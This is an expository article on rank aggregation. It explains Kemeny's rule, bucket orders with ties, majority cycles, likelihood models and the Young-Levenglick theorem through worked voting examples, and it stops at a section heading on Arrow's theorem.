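# Kemeny consensus and optimal bucket orders: combining rankings when ties are allowed

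## Rankings, ties and pairwise counts

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same items into one. The problem developed in voting theory, where each ranking is a ballot and the items are candidates, but it also arises in other fields. Figure-skating judges each rank the skaters, and their rankings must be combined into one order of finish. A meta-search engine sends a query to several search engines and merges their results. Researchers who date fossil sites may have many plausible chronologies and want one.

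Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements in total with the voters' rankings. The optimal bucket order problem, which Gionis and colleagues posed in 2006, allows ties and picks the ranking closest to a table of pairwise preference shares. Both use pairwise comparisons, but they can give different results on the same votes.

Applications differ in their numbers of voters and candidates. An election has many voters and few candidates. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) points out that merging search results involves few voters, the search engines, and many candidates, the web pages. Each engine covers a different part of the web and shows only its first few hundred results, so parts of the lists barely overlap.

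*Seriation in Paleontological Data Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (Puolamäki, Fortelius and Mannila, 2006) orders European mammal fossil sites by age, using the genera found at each. Many of these sites are isolated quarries, so rock layers can't show which is older. The paper's probabilistic model assumes that each genus appears, lives for an unbroken stretch and dies out, and it allows for missing and mistaken finds. The method draws a large sample of site orderings, favoring those that fit the finds well, and counts how often site i comes before site j. Each sampled ordering thus serves as a voter. For most pairs, nearly all the orderings agreed on which site came first. They agreed less within some blocks of sites, the largest of which covers roughly 8 to 5 million years ago, when the mammals changed little. If two sites have exactly the same genera, each is counted as coming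 first half the time, whatever the sample.

Listing every site in that block in a definite order would imply knowledge that nobody has. The talk abstract *Finding Total and Partial Orders from Data for Seriation* (2008) gives this as the reason for allowing ties, noting that groups of items can have practically equal ranks and that a ranking with ties keeps the essential order without overfitting the data.

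### Profiles, strict rankings and bucket orders

A *profile* is the list of input rankings, one per voter. There are m voters (or judges, or search engines) and n items. A *strict ranking* orders all the items without ties.

A *bucket order*, also called a weak order, is a complete ranking that allows ties. It is an ordered sequence of groups, called buckets, whose members tie with one another. Bars separate the buckets, so a | b c ranks a first, with b and c tied behind it. A strict ranking is a bucket order with one item in each bucket, and a bucket order with only one bucket ties all the items. Ties must be transitive, meaning that if a ties with b and b ties with c, then a ties with c.

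The meaning of a tie on a ballot is not always clear. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, follow the tradition of treating a tie as indifference. Real ballots often contain blanks instead. When Oakland, California, elected a school director for its District 4 in November 2022, 2,327 people ranked Mike Hutchinson first and left the other two lines empty. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, read such ballots as ties for last place, meaning that the voter prefers Hutchinson to both rivals and has no preference between them.

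That is one convention among several, and Romano and colleagues set out two others. The first counts a pair only when the voter ranked both items, which makes sense when people rank only the films they have seen, because a blank then expresses no judgment. The second drops only the pairs in which the voter ranked neither item. It treats a voter who names three favorites out of seven as having put each of them above the other four and expressed no view on the order of those four. The choice changes the counts, so anyone reporting a consensus ranking should state which convention they used.

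Two small profiles show most of the problems that can arise. In profile P, three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a. In profile Q, three voters submit one ranking each: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b.

### Pairwise counts and the pair order matrix

The *pairwise margin* of one item over another is the number of voters who rank the first above the second minus the number who rank the second above the first. In P, three voters rank a above b and two rank b above a, so a's margin over b is 1. All five rank b above c, so b's margin over c is 5.

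The *pair order matrix* has one row and one column per item. Its entry for (a, b) is the number of voters who put a above b, plus half the number who tie them, divided by the total number of voters. The entries for (a, b) and (b, a) add up to 1, and each item's entry against itself is 0.5.

| Pair | P: votes for and against | P: margin | P: share | Q: votes for and against | Q: margin | Q: share |
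|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| b over c | 5 to 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| a over c | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 to 2 | −1 | 1/3 |

The matrix of P has rows (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), (0.4, 0.5, 1) and (0.4, 0, 0.5). A share equals 1/2 plus the margin divided by 2m, so shares and margins measure the same quantity on different scales. For a over b in P, the share is 0.5 + 1/10 = 0.6.

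The matrix reduces a million voters' ballots on ten items to 45 numbers, one for each pair. If two voters rank a and b in opposite orders, the entry for that pair is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if both declare a tie. The share and the margin are therefore the same whether the two voters disagree completely or agree completely. Keeping the two raw counts, for and against, preserves this distinction, which becomes important once a rule penalizes ties.

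In *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs*, Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2025) represent a bucket order as a matrix with 1 where the row item comes before the column item, 0.5 where the two tie and 0 where the row item comes after. Every such matrix is a pair order matrix, but not every pair order matrix represents a bucket order. Observed shares take values like 0.6, which no bucket order produces. Even a matrix containing only 0, 0.5 and 1 might tie a with b and b with c while putting a strictly above c, which no bucket order can do. Such data arise easily, for instance when neighboring fossil sites are indistinguishable and distant ones are not.

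### When majorities run in a circle

The obvious way to combine rankings is to order each pair of items by majority vote. This works on P, where majorities put a above b, a above c and b above c, giving the single list a, b, c. Item a is also a *Condorcet winner*, meaning an item that beats every other item in pairwise majority votes.

A Condorcet winner need not have many first places. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, Nick Begich had 53,810 first choices, the fewest of the three main candidates, and was eliminated in the first round of the count. Graham-Squire and McCune calculated from the ballots that he beat Sarah Palin head-to-head by 101,229 to 63,621 and Mary Peltola, who won the seat, by 93,052 to 79,558.

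The majority method fails on profile Q. Suppose we put two items in order by majority vote, then compare the third with the lower of them and leave it at the bottom if it loses. If we start with a and b, a beats b and b beats c, so the ranking is a, b, c. Starting with b and c gives b, c, a, and starting with c and a gives c, a, b. The same votes produce three different rankings, depending on which pair we compare first, and each ranks its first item above its last, although two of the three voters prefer the last.

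One majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and another prefers c to a. These preferences form a *majority cycle*, so any list of the three items must contradict at least one majority, however it is sorted. Q is also symmetrical, since renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots. The votes therefore provide no reason to put any particular item first.

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet usually gets the credit for this discovery, which he published in 1785. The defects of plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite, led him to pairwise comparison. According to Barnett's *The French Connection*, he considered plurality voting reliable only when some candidate has a majority of the first places. Pairwise comparison, however, can produce a cycle, which Davenport and Kalagnanam's *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*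 illustrates with the ballots of Q.

Cycles occur in practice. The Oakland election had one, which McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, reconstructed from the full set of ballots. Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Over the 26,432 ballots, the three winning shares are about 0.505, 0.511 and 0.501, counting each tie as one half. Hutchinson was the rightful winner under the city's rules, which eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer the votes, although 48 more voters preferred Manigo to him than preferred him to Manigo.

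A year earlier, a city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis had five candidates and a cycle at the top. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a voting method for such cases, reports that Arab, Gordon and Worlobah each lost one head-to-head contest, to another of the three. Anderson beat only Gaskin, who beat nobody. The majorities therefore place Anderson fourth and Gaskin fifth but don't settle the order of the first three. McCune cautions that voters could rank only three candidates, and that the cycle might have disappeared had they been able to rank all five.

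Public elections without a Condorcet winner are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune found just one among 182 American contests in which nobody had a majority of first choices. In the larger collections in *BallotRank*, 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones had a Condorcet winner. By contrast, only 73.62 percent of 22,309 online polls had one. Pairwise ties may explain part of that gap, since a poll with few voters can lack a Condorcet winner merely because two options tie head to head.

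These figures understate the problem for anyone who needs the whole ranking, because a cycle among the middle places leaves those places undecided even when there is a Condorcet winner. Davenport and Kalagnanam cite a 1998 study by Michel Truchon that found cycles involving 9 of 23 skaters in Olympic figure skating, where small panels judge many competitors.

### How many rankings there are, and what makes the search hard

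When majority preferences don't determine a ranking, one can score every possible ranking against the votes and keep the best. This is quick for three items, but the number of strict rankings of n items is n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for three items and 3,628,800 for ten.

Allowing ties adds many more possible rankings. The number of bucket orders with b buckets is the number of ways to split the items into b groups, multiplied by the b! ways to order those groups. Summing over b gives the total. Three items have 1 bucket order with one bucket, 3 × 2 = 6 with two and 6 with three, or 13 in all. Mathematicians call these totals the ordered Bell numbers or Fubini numbers. The entry *Fubini numbers* in OEIS, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists 102,247,563 for ten items, about 28 times the number of strict rankings. At twenty items the factor is about 1,100. A computer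 that scored a billion rankings a second would need 77 years for the strict rankings of twenty items and about 85,000 years for the bucket orders.

A problem with many possible answers is not necessarily hard. Sorting ten numbers means picking one of 3,628,800 orders, but 45 comparisons are always enough. Kemeny's rule and the optimal bucket order problem, though, are both *NP-hard*. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed proof of a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this is unproven. NP-hardness describes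 the worst inputs of each size, and Davenport and Kalagnanam warn that it may not reflect how hard the problems met in practice are.

When finding an exact Kemeny ranking would take too long, people often use an algorithm whose ranking is provably not too far from optimal. Under Kemeny's rule, an algorithm's *approximation ratio* is a guaranteed upper limit on the ratio between its ranking's number of pairwise disagreements with the voters and the minimum possible number. Dwork and colleagues efficiently compute the ranking with the smallest total Spearman footrule distance to the voters' rankings. The footrule distance between two rankings adds up how many places each item moves. The resulting ranking never has more than twice the minimum number of disagreements, so the method has an approximation ratio of 2, though on most inputs it may do far better. The guarantee is less useful when the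 voters are badly divided, because then even the worst ranking can have fewer than twice the minimum number of disagreements.

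## Kemeny's rule: the ranking closest to all the votes

Kemeny treated the voters' rankings as data and asked which single ranking represents them best. His answer depends on a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The *Kendall tau distance* between two strict rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. The rankings a, b, c and b, c, a put a and b in opposite orders, and also a and c, but both put b above c, so the distance between them is 2.

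The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighboring items that turns one ranking into the other. For example, two swaps, a with b and then a with c, turn a, b, c into b, c, a. The largest possible distance, between a ranking and its reverse, is n(n − 1)/2. Dwork and colleagues note that a computer can find the distance in time proportional to n log n, without checking every pair.

Other measures exist, such as the footrule, but Kemeny listed five conditions and showed that only this distance meets them all. The distance must obey the usual laws of distance, such as the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distances must add up when one ranking lies between two others, and renaming the items must change nothing. If two rankings differ only within a block of consecutive items, the distance must depend on that block alone. The last condition fixes the unit,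 and in Kemeny's own unit each disagreement counts as 2. Can and Storcken (2013) proved in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* that the block condition follows from the other four.

### The Kemeny score

The *Kemeny score* of a ranking is the sum of its Kendall tau distances to all the voters' rankings. A *Kemeny ranking* is a strict ranking with the lowest score, and Kemeny's rule returns every such ranking.

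In profile P, the ranking a, b, c is at distance 0 from the three voters who submitted it and distance 2 from the two who submitted b, c, a, so it scores 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. The ranking b, a, c is one swap away from every ballot and scores 5. In profile Q, each of the three ballots is at distance 2 from each of the other two, so each scores 4. The table lists all six possible rankings. Its other columns show the total margin of the pairwise majorities that each ranking contradicts.

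| Ranking | P: Kemeny score | P: margins overruled | Q: Kemeny score | Q: margins overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 11 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

P has one Kemeny ranking, a, b, c. Q has three, which are its ballots. A drawing in Monjardet's *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics* makes the result for Q easy to see. The six rankings are the corners of a hexagon, and an edge joins any two that differ by one swap, so the distance between two rankings is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The ballots of Q occupy every other corner. A corner with a ballot is 0, 2 and 2 steps from the three ballots, a total of 4, and an empty corner is 1, 1 and 3 steps from them, a total of 5.

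### Overruled majorities

In each profile, the two columns of the table differ by a constant, 4 in P and 3 in Q. To see why, add up the disagreements pair by pair instead of voter by voter. Suppose s voters put x above y and t voters put y above x, with s at least as large as t. If the ranking puts x above y, it disagrees with t voters on this pair. If it puts y above x, it disagrees with s voters, and s = t + (s − t). The pair therefore costs t in either case, and it costs the margin s − t on top when the ranking overrules the majority. Summing over all pairs gives

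Kemeny score = (sum over pairs of the smaller count) + (sum of the margins overruled).

The sum of the smaller counts depends only on the votes, so a ranking that minimizes the total of the overruled margins also minimizes the total distance. The smaller counts are 2, 0 and 2 in P, which add up to 4, and 1, 1 and 1 in Q, which add up to 3. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) both use this identity because the overruled margins are easier to reason about than the distances.

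No ranking can score below the sum of the smaller counts from each pair. A ranking reaches that score if it follows every majority, which is possible only when the majorities contain no cycle. Applying Kemeny's rule requires only the pair order matrix and the number of voters, not the individual ballots.

When three items form a cycle, the identity implies that the Kemeny ranking overrules the majority with the smallest margin. In the Oakland school director election, the smallest margin is Manigo's 48 votes over Hutchinson, so the Kemeny ranking is Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo. Ballots that tie two candidates don't affect this calculation, because a tied pair adds the same distance whichever way the result orders it.

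### Removing the cycles at least cost

The *majority graph* has a point for each item and, for every pair with a majority, an arrow from the winner to the loser, labeled with the margin. If we write the items from left to right in the order of a ranking, the arrows that point right are the majorities the ranking follows, and those that point left are the majorities it overrules.

If we reverse all the arrows that point left, every arrow points right and no cycle remains. A set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle is a *feedback arc set*, so each ranking gives one, whose weight is the total of the margins the ranking overrules. Conversely, if reversing a set of arrows removes every cycle, we can then line up the items so that every arrow points right. Any arrow that pointed left in this order before the reversal must belong to the set, so the margins this ranking overrules total at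 most the set's weight. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore the same task as finding the lightest feedback arc set, which is NP-hard. Many papers delete the arrows instead of reversing them, and Madarasi explains why the minimum weight is the same.

Among the sets of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle, the one with the smallest total margin need not have the fewest arrows. In an example from Monjardet, seven voters rank four items. Three voters submit c, b, a, d; two submit b, a, d, c; and two submit a, d, c, b. Majorities put b above a, a above d, d above c and c above b, which is a cycle. Reversing only the arrow from c to b, which has a margin of 3, would remove every cycle and give the ranking b, a, d, c. The arrows from a to c and from d to c have a margin of 1 each, so reversing both gives a total of 2. The result is the Kemeny ranking c, b, a, d, which has a Kemeny score of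 14, against 15 for b, a, d, c.

### The most likely true ranking

Condorcet treated the voters' rankings as evidence rather than as opinions to reconcile. He supposed that the items have a true order of merit, which voters sometimes misjudge. In his model, each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of every other judgment.

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, starts with a choice between two options. Suppose 100 voters split 55 to 45 and each is right 60 percent of the time. The split is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as it is if the minority is right, because each of the majority's ten extra votes contributes a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. Picking the hypothesis that makes the data most probable is called *maximum likelihood estimation*.

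The same reasoning covers longer rankings. With m voters and n items there are M = m × n(n − 1)/2 pairwise judgments. If a given ranking is the true one and its Kemeny score is K, then M − K of those judgments are correct and K are wrong. The probability of the votes is therefore proportional to

p^(M − K) × (1 − p)^K = p^M × ((1 − p)/p)^K.

Since p is greater than one half, (1 − p)/p is less than 1, so the likelihood falls as K rises. The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the lowest Kemeny score, and it is the same for any p above one half.

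Young applies this to an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters, recast as a choice among three policies for reducing crime. Hiring more police (a) beats longer sentences (b) by 33 to 27. Longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts (c) by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. Of the 180 pairwise judgments, 104 agree with the ranking b, c, a and 100 agree with a, b, c. Fewer agree with each of the other four rankings. At p = 0.6, b, c, a is about five times (1.5⁴) as likely as a, b, c. At p = 0.51, it is only about 1.17 times as likely.

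Condorcet solved the problem for two and three items, but his instructions for larger numbers are ambiguous. Young argued in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) that Condorcet had proposed a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Monjardet accepts this reading and credits Marc Barbut with proving, in a 1966 paper, that the rankings with the most pairwise support are exactly Kemeny's.

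### Cyclic ballots and the Mallows model

In Condorcet's model, a voter judges every pair separately, so the judgments may form a cycle. With three items this happens with probability p(1 − p), so at p = 0.6 about 24 percent of the ballots would not be rankings. The textbook *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that independent judgments and transitive ballots are incompatible assumptions, and drops the assumption of transitivity. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, note that allowing cyclic ballots does not harm the estimation.

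One can also keep the ballots transitive by changing the model slightly. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes a voter who judges all the pairs, throws the result away if it contains a cycle and starts again. This procedure is equivalent to the *Mallows model*, a standard probability distribution over rankings. It has a central ranking, which plays the part of the truth, and a dispersion θ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ballot at Kendall tau distance d from the center is

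θ^d / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the procedure with restarts, θ = (1 − p)/p. Every possible center has the same number of rankings at each distance, so Z doesn't depend on the center. The likelihood of a whole profile is θ^K / Z^m, and a Kemeny ranking maximizes it once more.

Discarding the cyclic ballots makes voters more accurate on items that are far apart in the central ranking. For neighboring items, the chance of a correct order is still the original p, which equals 1/(1 + θ). With three items and p = 0.6, a voter orders the first and second items correctly 60 percent of the time and the first and last about 66 percent of the time. This seems more realistic than Condorcet's uniform accuracy, since a large difference in merit should be easier to see than a small one.

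*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) estimates the dispersion θ from real election votes, taking any Kemeny ranking as the center. For P the best-fitting θ is about 0.43, which corresponds to voters ordering neighboring items correctly 70 percent of the time, though five ballots are little evidence. As θ approaches 1, all ballots become equally likely, and *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) notes that the central ranking then becomes impossible to identify.

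### Where the statistical argument is weak

The most likely ranking can still have less than a 50 percent chance of being the true order. If all six orders of a, b and c are equally probable before the vote and p = 0.6, then given the votes in P, the Kemeny ranking a, b, c has a 42 percent chance, and b, a, c has a 28 percent chance.

The most likely ranking also does not always begin with the item most likely to be best. Young's 1988 paper observes that Borda's rule, which orders items by the total number of pairwise votes they receive, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best item. This happens in P if the voters are poor judges. Item b gets 7 pairwise votes, 2 against a and 5 against c, while a gets 6. At p = 0.55, b has a 44 percent chance of being the best item and a has 40 percent, although a heads the most likely ranking and has three of the five first places. Item a becomes more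 likely than b to be best when p exceeds about 0.594. Estimating the best item is therefore a different problem from estimating the whole order.

The assumption that voters are equally skilled is also open to question. Young shows that when skill varies, each vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's probability of being right. A voter who is right 90 percent of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time. Kemeny's rule works the same way with weighted votes, as long as the weights are known.

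Dependence between voters is harder to correct for. Judges who read the same reviews make the same mistakes, and the formula counts each repetition as new evidence. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) adds that under such a model a small group of colluding voters can change the outcome drastically. The argument also relies heavily on independence. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, without it, every voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimator for some model of the voters' errors. Even with independent voters, other error models lead to other rules, such as Borda's. The likelihood argument therefore supports Kemeny's rule only as far as one believes that voters err the way Condorcet's or Mallows's model describes.

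Finally, there may be no true ranking to estimate. Search engines and skating judges are arguably trying to measure something, but people voting on where to go for dinner mostly aren't. For votes like these, the argument for Kemeny's rule has to be that it finds a good compromise.

### Why a median and not a mean

The median of a list of numbers minimizes the total distance to them, and the mean minimizes the total squared distance. Both ideas carry over to rankings. A Kemeny ranking is a median, and according to Romano and colleagues this has become the most prominent definition of a consensus ranking. Kemeny left open whether the median or the mean was better.

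The median and the mean can differ. In P, the squared distances to the votes add up to 3 × 0 + 2 × 4 = 8 for the ranking a, b, c, and to 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5 for b, a, c. The mean is therefore b, a, c, although three of the five voters submitted a, b, c.

Young argues for the median with a larger example. Of 41 voters, 21 submit a, b, c; 5 submit b, c, a; 4 submit c, a, b; and 11 submit c, b, a. The median is a, b, c, the ranking that an absolute majority submitted, but the mean is b, a, c because of the 11 voters who submitted c, b, a. Changing the result from a, b, c to b, a, c reduces the distance for each of these 11 from 3 to 2, so the squared distance falls by 5. For each of the 21 majority voters, the distance rises from 0 to 1, so the squared distance rises by 1. Each of the 11 therefore counts five times as much as a majority voter on a against b, only because the 11 also disagree with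 the majority about c. Under the median, each voter counts once on each pair.

This is a good argument if the aim is to weigh everyone equally on every question. The mean has an advantage for a group that wants to leave nobody far from the result. In P it keeps all five voters within one swap, while the median leaves two voters two swaps away. But the mean cannot be computed from the pairwise counts. The ballots a, b, c and c, b, a give one vote each way on every pair, and so do b, c, a and a, c, b. Yet the sum of squared distances from the ranking a, b, c is 9 for the first two ballots and 5 for the other two.

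### Several winners

A profile may have several Kemeny rankings, just as the median of an even number of numbers may be any value between the middle two. Madarasi shows that with two voters, the Kemeny rankings are exactly those that keep the voters' order for every pair on which they agree. If the ballots are a, b, c and b, c, a, the voters agree only that b comes above c, so a, b, c; b, a, c; and b, c, a all tie for the lowest score. If the two ballots are exact opposites, all n! rankings tie.

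This can happen even with an odd number of voters, as in Q, whose three Kemeny rankings each put a different item first. Choosing among them requires something other than the votes, such as a lottery or a chair's decision. Software that prints a single Kemeny ranking may hide such a choice.

A profile has only one Kemeny ranking when no pair is tied and the majorities contain no cycle. Each item's place is then one more than the number of items that beat it, as Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) note in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*. Both conditions hold if every pair has more than two thirds of the voters on one side. In a cycle of three items, each ballot can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three winning shares average at most 2/3. Longer cycles are ruled out too, because when no pair is tied, three of the items in any longer cycle also form a cycle, as Davenport and Kalagnanam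 show. Q is exactly at this limit, with all three shares at 2/3.

A unique Kemeny ranking can still describe the voters badly. P has one Kemeny ranking, at an average distance of 0.8 from the voters, but the voters belong to two camps. For such cases, Clémençon and Irurozki propose reporting several rankings with weights. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the ballots by whether they rank i above j, for some pair i and j, and finds a Kemeny ranking for each group. Splitting P by whether a is above b separates the two camps and gives the ranking a, b, c with weight 3/5 and b, c, a with weight 2/5. The average distance falls to zero, but the voters no longer have a single ranking to act on.

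## How Kemeny's rule differs from other voting rules

In profile P, where three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a, Kemeny's rule puts a first and Borda's rule puts b first. Borda's rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, gives an item one point for every item below it on each ballot. In P, b gets 7 points and a gets 6, because b beats c by more votes than a does, which makes up for b's loss to a.

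### Other ways to count the same votes

Copeland's rule orders the items by how many pairwise majorities they win, however narrowly. Slater's rule also ignores the size of the majorities. It returns a ranking that overrules the fewest majorities, whereas Kemeny's rule minimizes the total margin of the majorities it overrules.

Ranked pairs, which *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) traces to Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 work, sorts the pairwise majorities from largest margin to smallest. It accepts each majority in turn, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted, and the accepted majorities determine the ranking. Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities leading from one item to another. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x.

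The mean ranking rule picks the ranking with the smallest total squared distance to the ballots. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) call it the Squared Kemeny rule in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*. It is the only rule compared here that needs more than the pairwise counts.

These rules can rank the same ballots differently. In Monjardet's example with seven voters, three submit c, b, a, d; two submit b, a, d, c; and two submit a, d, c, b. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all return c, b, a, d. Slater's rule returns b, a, d, c, which overrules one majority, while Kemeny's ranking overrules two. Copeland's rule ties a and b, with two wins each, ahead of c and d, with one each. Borda's rule gives a, b, c, d, with 13, 12, 11 and 6 points, and Squared Kemeny gives a, c, b, d. Depending on the rule, a, b or c can come first, but d cannot, since all seven voters prefer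 a to d.

### What majorities can settle

Condorcet attacked Borda's rule with an example that Young retells. In it, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, yet Paul wins on Borda points. Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places, Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each is last on 11 ballots. Paul would therefore win with any point values that make a first place worth more than a second. Condorcet blamed the method's use of comparisons with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

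A supporter of Borda's rule could argue that b is the better compromise in P, because b is first or second on every ballot while a is last on two of the five. But a voter who puts b far above a has only ranked other items between them, which may depend on which items happened to be included, and doesn't necessarily feel strongly about b and a.

Condorcet's principle is that an item which beats every other in pairwise majority votes should come first, but it doesn't constrain the remaining places. Michel Truchon's *extended Condorcet criterion* does so by requiring that if every item in a group beats every item outside it, the whole group must rank above the rest. In the Minneapolis council race, this criterion fixes the last two places, whatever the order of the three candidates in the cycle.

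Kemeny's rule meets this criterion. If a ranking mixed the two groups, some item of the second group would be immediately above some item of the first. Swapping these two items would leave the order of every other pair unchanged and lower the Kemeny score by their margin, so the mixed ranking cannot have the lowest score.

### The theorem of Young and Levenglick

The swap argument resembles an axiom in Young and Levenglick (1977), *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, a research report that became a journal article in 1978. They consider rules that return one strict ranking for each profile, or several if there is a tie, and impose three conditions on these rules.

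*Neutrality* means that the rule treats all items alike, so renaming the items on the ballots renames them in the result and changes nothing else.

*Reinforcement*, also called consistency, requires that if a rule returns some of the same rankings for two separate electorates, it returns exactly those common rankings for the merged electorate. For example, if two committees each arrive at the ranking a, b, c, they should still arrive at a, b, c when their votes are combined.

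Their *Condorcet condition* applies to items that are adjacent in a returned ranking. If a majority prefers x to y, no returned ranking may put y immediately above x. If x and y tie in the pairwise vote and are adjacent in a returned ranking, the ranking with the two swapped must also be returned. A ranking may still go against the majority preference between items that are further apart, and it must do so when the majority preferences form a cycle.

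By the theorem, Kemeny's rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. It is neutral because it depends only on the votes, and it meets the Condorcet condition by the swap argument. It satisfies reinforcement because a ranking's score in the merged electorate is the sum of its scores in the two parts. A ranking with the lowest score in both parts therefore has the lowest sum, and any ranking that scores higher than it in either part has a higher sum.

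Proving that no other rule qualifies is harder. The first step is to show that the result depends only on the margins. Suppose two profiles have the same margins and a third has exactly opposite margins. Merging the third with either of the others makes every pair tie, so the Condorcet condition requires the rule to return every ranking. By reinforcement, adding a profile that returns every ranking doesn't change the result. Merging all three profiles therefore gives the same result as the first alone, since the other two together return every ranking. By the same argument, it gives the same result as the second alone, so the first two profiles have the same result.

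The next step is to show that on the cyclic profile Q the rule must return exactly the three rankings on the ballots (a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b), as Kemeny's does. Because Q is symmetric, a neutral rule must return these three, the other three or all six. In the last two cases, it returns b, a, c. Suppose a fourth voter now submits b, a, c. That ballot alone must produce b, a, c, so by reinforcement the four voters together must produce only b, a, c. But among these four voters, a ties with b and with c at 2 to 2. By the Condorcet condition, a can swap places with either neighbor, so the rule must also return a, b, c and b, c, a. This contradiction rules out the last two cases.

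For more items the proof becomes geometric. Each table of margins is a point in space, and each ranking's region is the set of points for which the rule returns that ranking. Reinforcement makes these regions convex, meaning that every point on the line segment between two points in a region is also in it, so the boundaries between regions are flat. Three-item cycles like Q, placed among items that tie with everything else, fix the angle of these boundaries. They force each vote to count equally on every pair where two neighboring rankings differ, as it does in the Kemeny score. The last step shows that the rule must return every ranking that ties for the lowest score.

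Young and Levenglick need much less than the full Condorcet condition. They require only that an item which ties with every other item can swap places with any neighbor in the result. Only three neutral rules with reinforcement meet this weaker requirement: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses each Kemeny ranking, and the rule that always returns every ranking. Of these, only Kemeny's rule returns a lone voter's ranking and no other.

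### What each condition costs

A neutral rule cannot always return a single ranking, because it must return at least three for Q. Any fixed way of breaking the tie, such as alphabetical order, favors some items over others.

Reinforcement excludes most of the Condorcet methods. By the theorem, any neutral rule that meets the Condorcet condition and sometimes differs from Kemeny's must violate it. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) uses this to show, without looking for counterexamples, that several rules based on majorities fail reinforcement. The weaker version of the theorem shows the same for Slater's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, all of which allow an item that ties with every other item to go anywhere in the ranking. Copeland's rule needs a separate example. It returns a, b, c for P. If nine more voters submit b, a, c; a, c, b; and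 c, b, a, three times each, every item has one pairwise win among those nine, so Copeland's rule returns all six rankings for them. Reinforcement then requires a, b, c for the combined voters, but b now beats both a and c by 8 to 6 and comes first.

For Kemeny's rule, reinforcement holds for whole rankings but not for winners. The Kemeny ranking of P is a, b, c. In a second electorate of ten, four voters submit a, c, b, three submit b, a, c and three submit c, b, a. The Kemeny ranking of this electorate is a, c, b, so both electorates put a first. Together, however, the fifteen voters prefer b to a by 8 to 7 and b to c by 8 to 7, so b is the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking is b, a, c. This does not violate reinforcement for whole rankings, because the two electorates have different Kemeny rankings.

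Young and Levenglick prove that a rule which returns only winners, and always picks the Condorcet winners (including those that tie with one another), must violate reinforcement. Among rules that return only winners, those that satisfy reinforcement and treat all voters and all candidates equally are exactly the rules that give points for places, such as Borda's. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that the conflict can arise without tied Condorcet winners with fewer than the 13 voters used in the older proof. Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict only because it returns whole rankings. Groups of voters agree on a whole ranking less often than on a winner, so reinforcement applies in fewer cases.

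Borda's rule and Squared Kemeny do not satisfy the Condorcet condition. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much power one thinks a bare majority should have. This is the main issue in the objection about minorities below.

### Arrow's theorem and local independence

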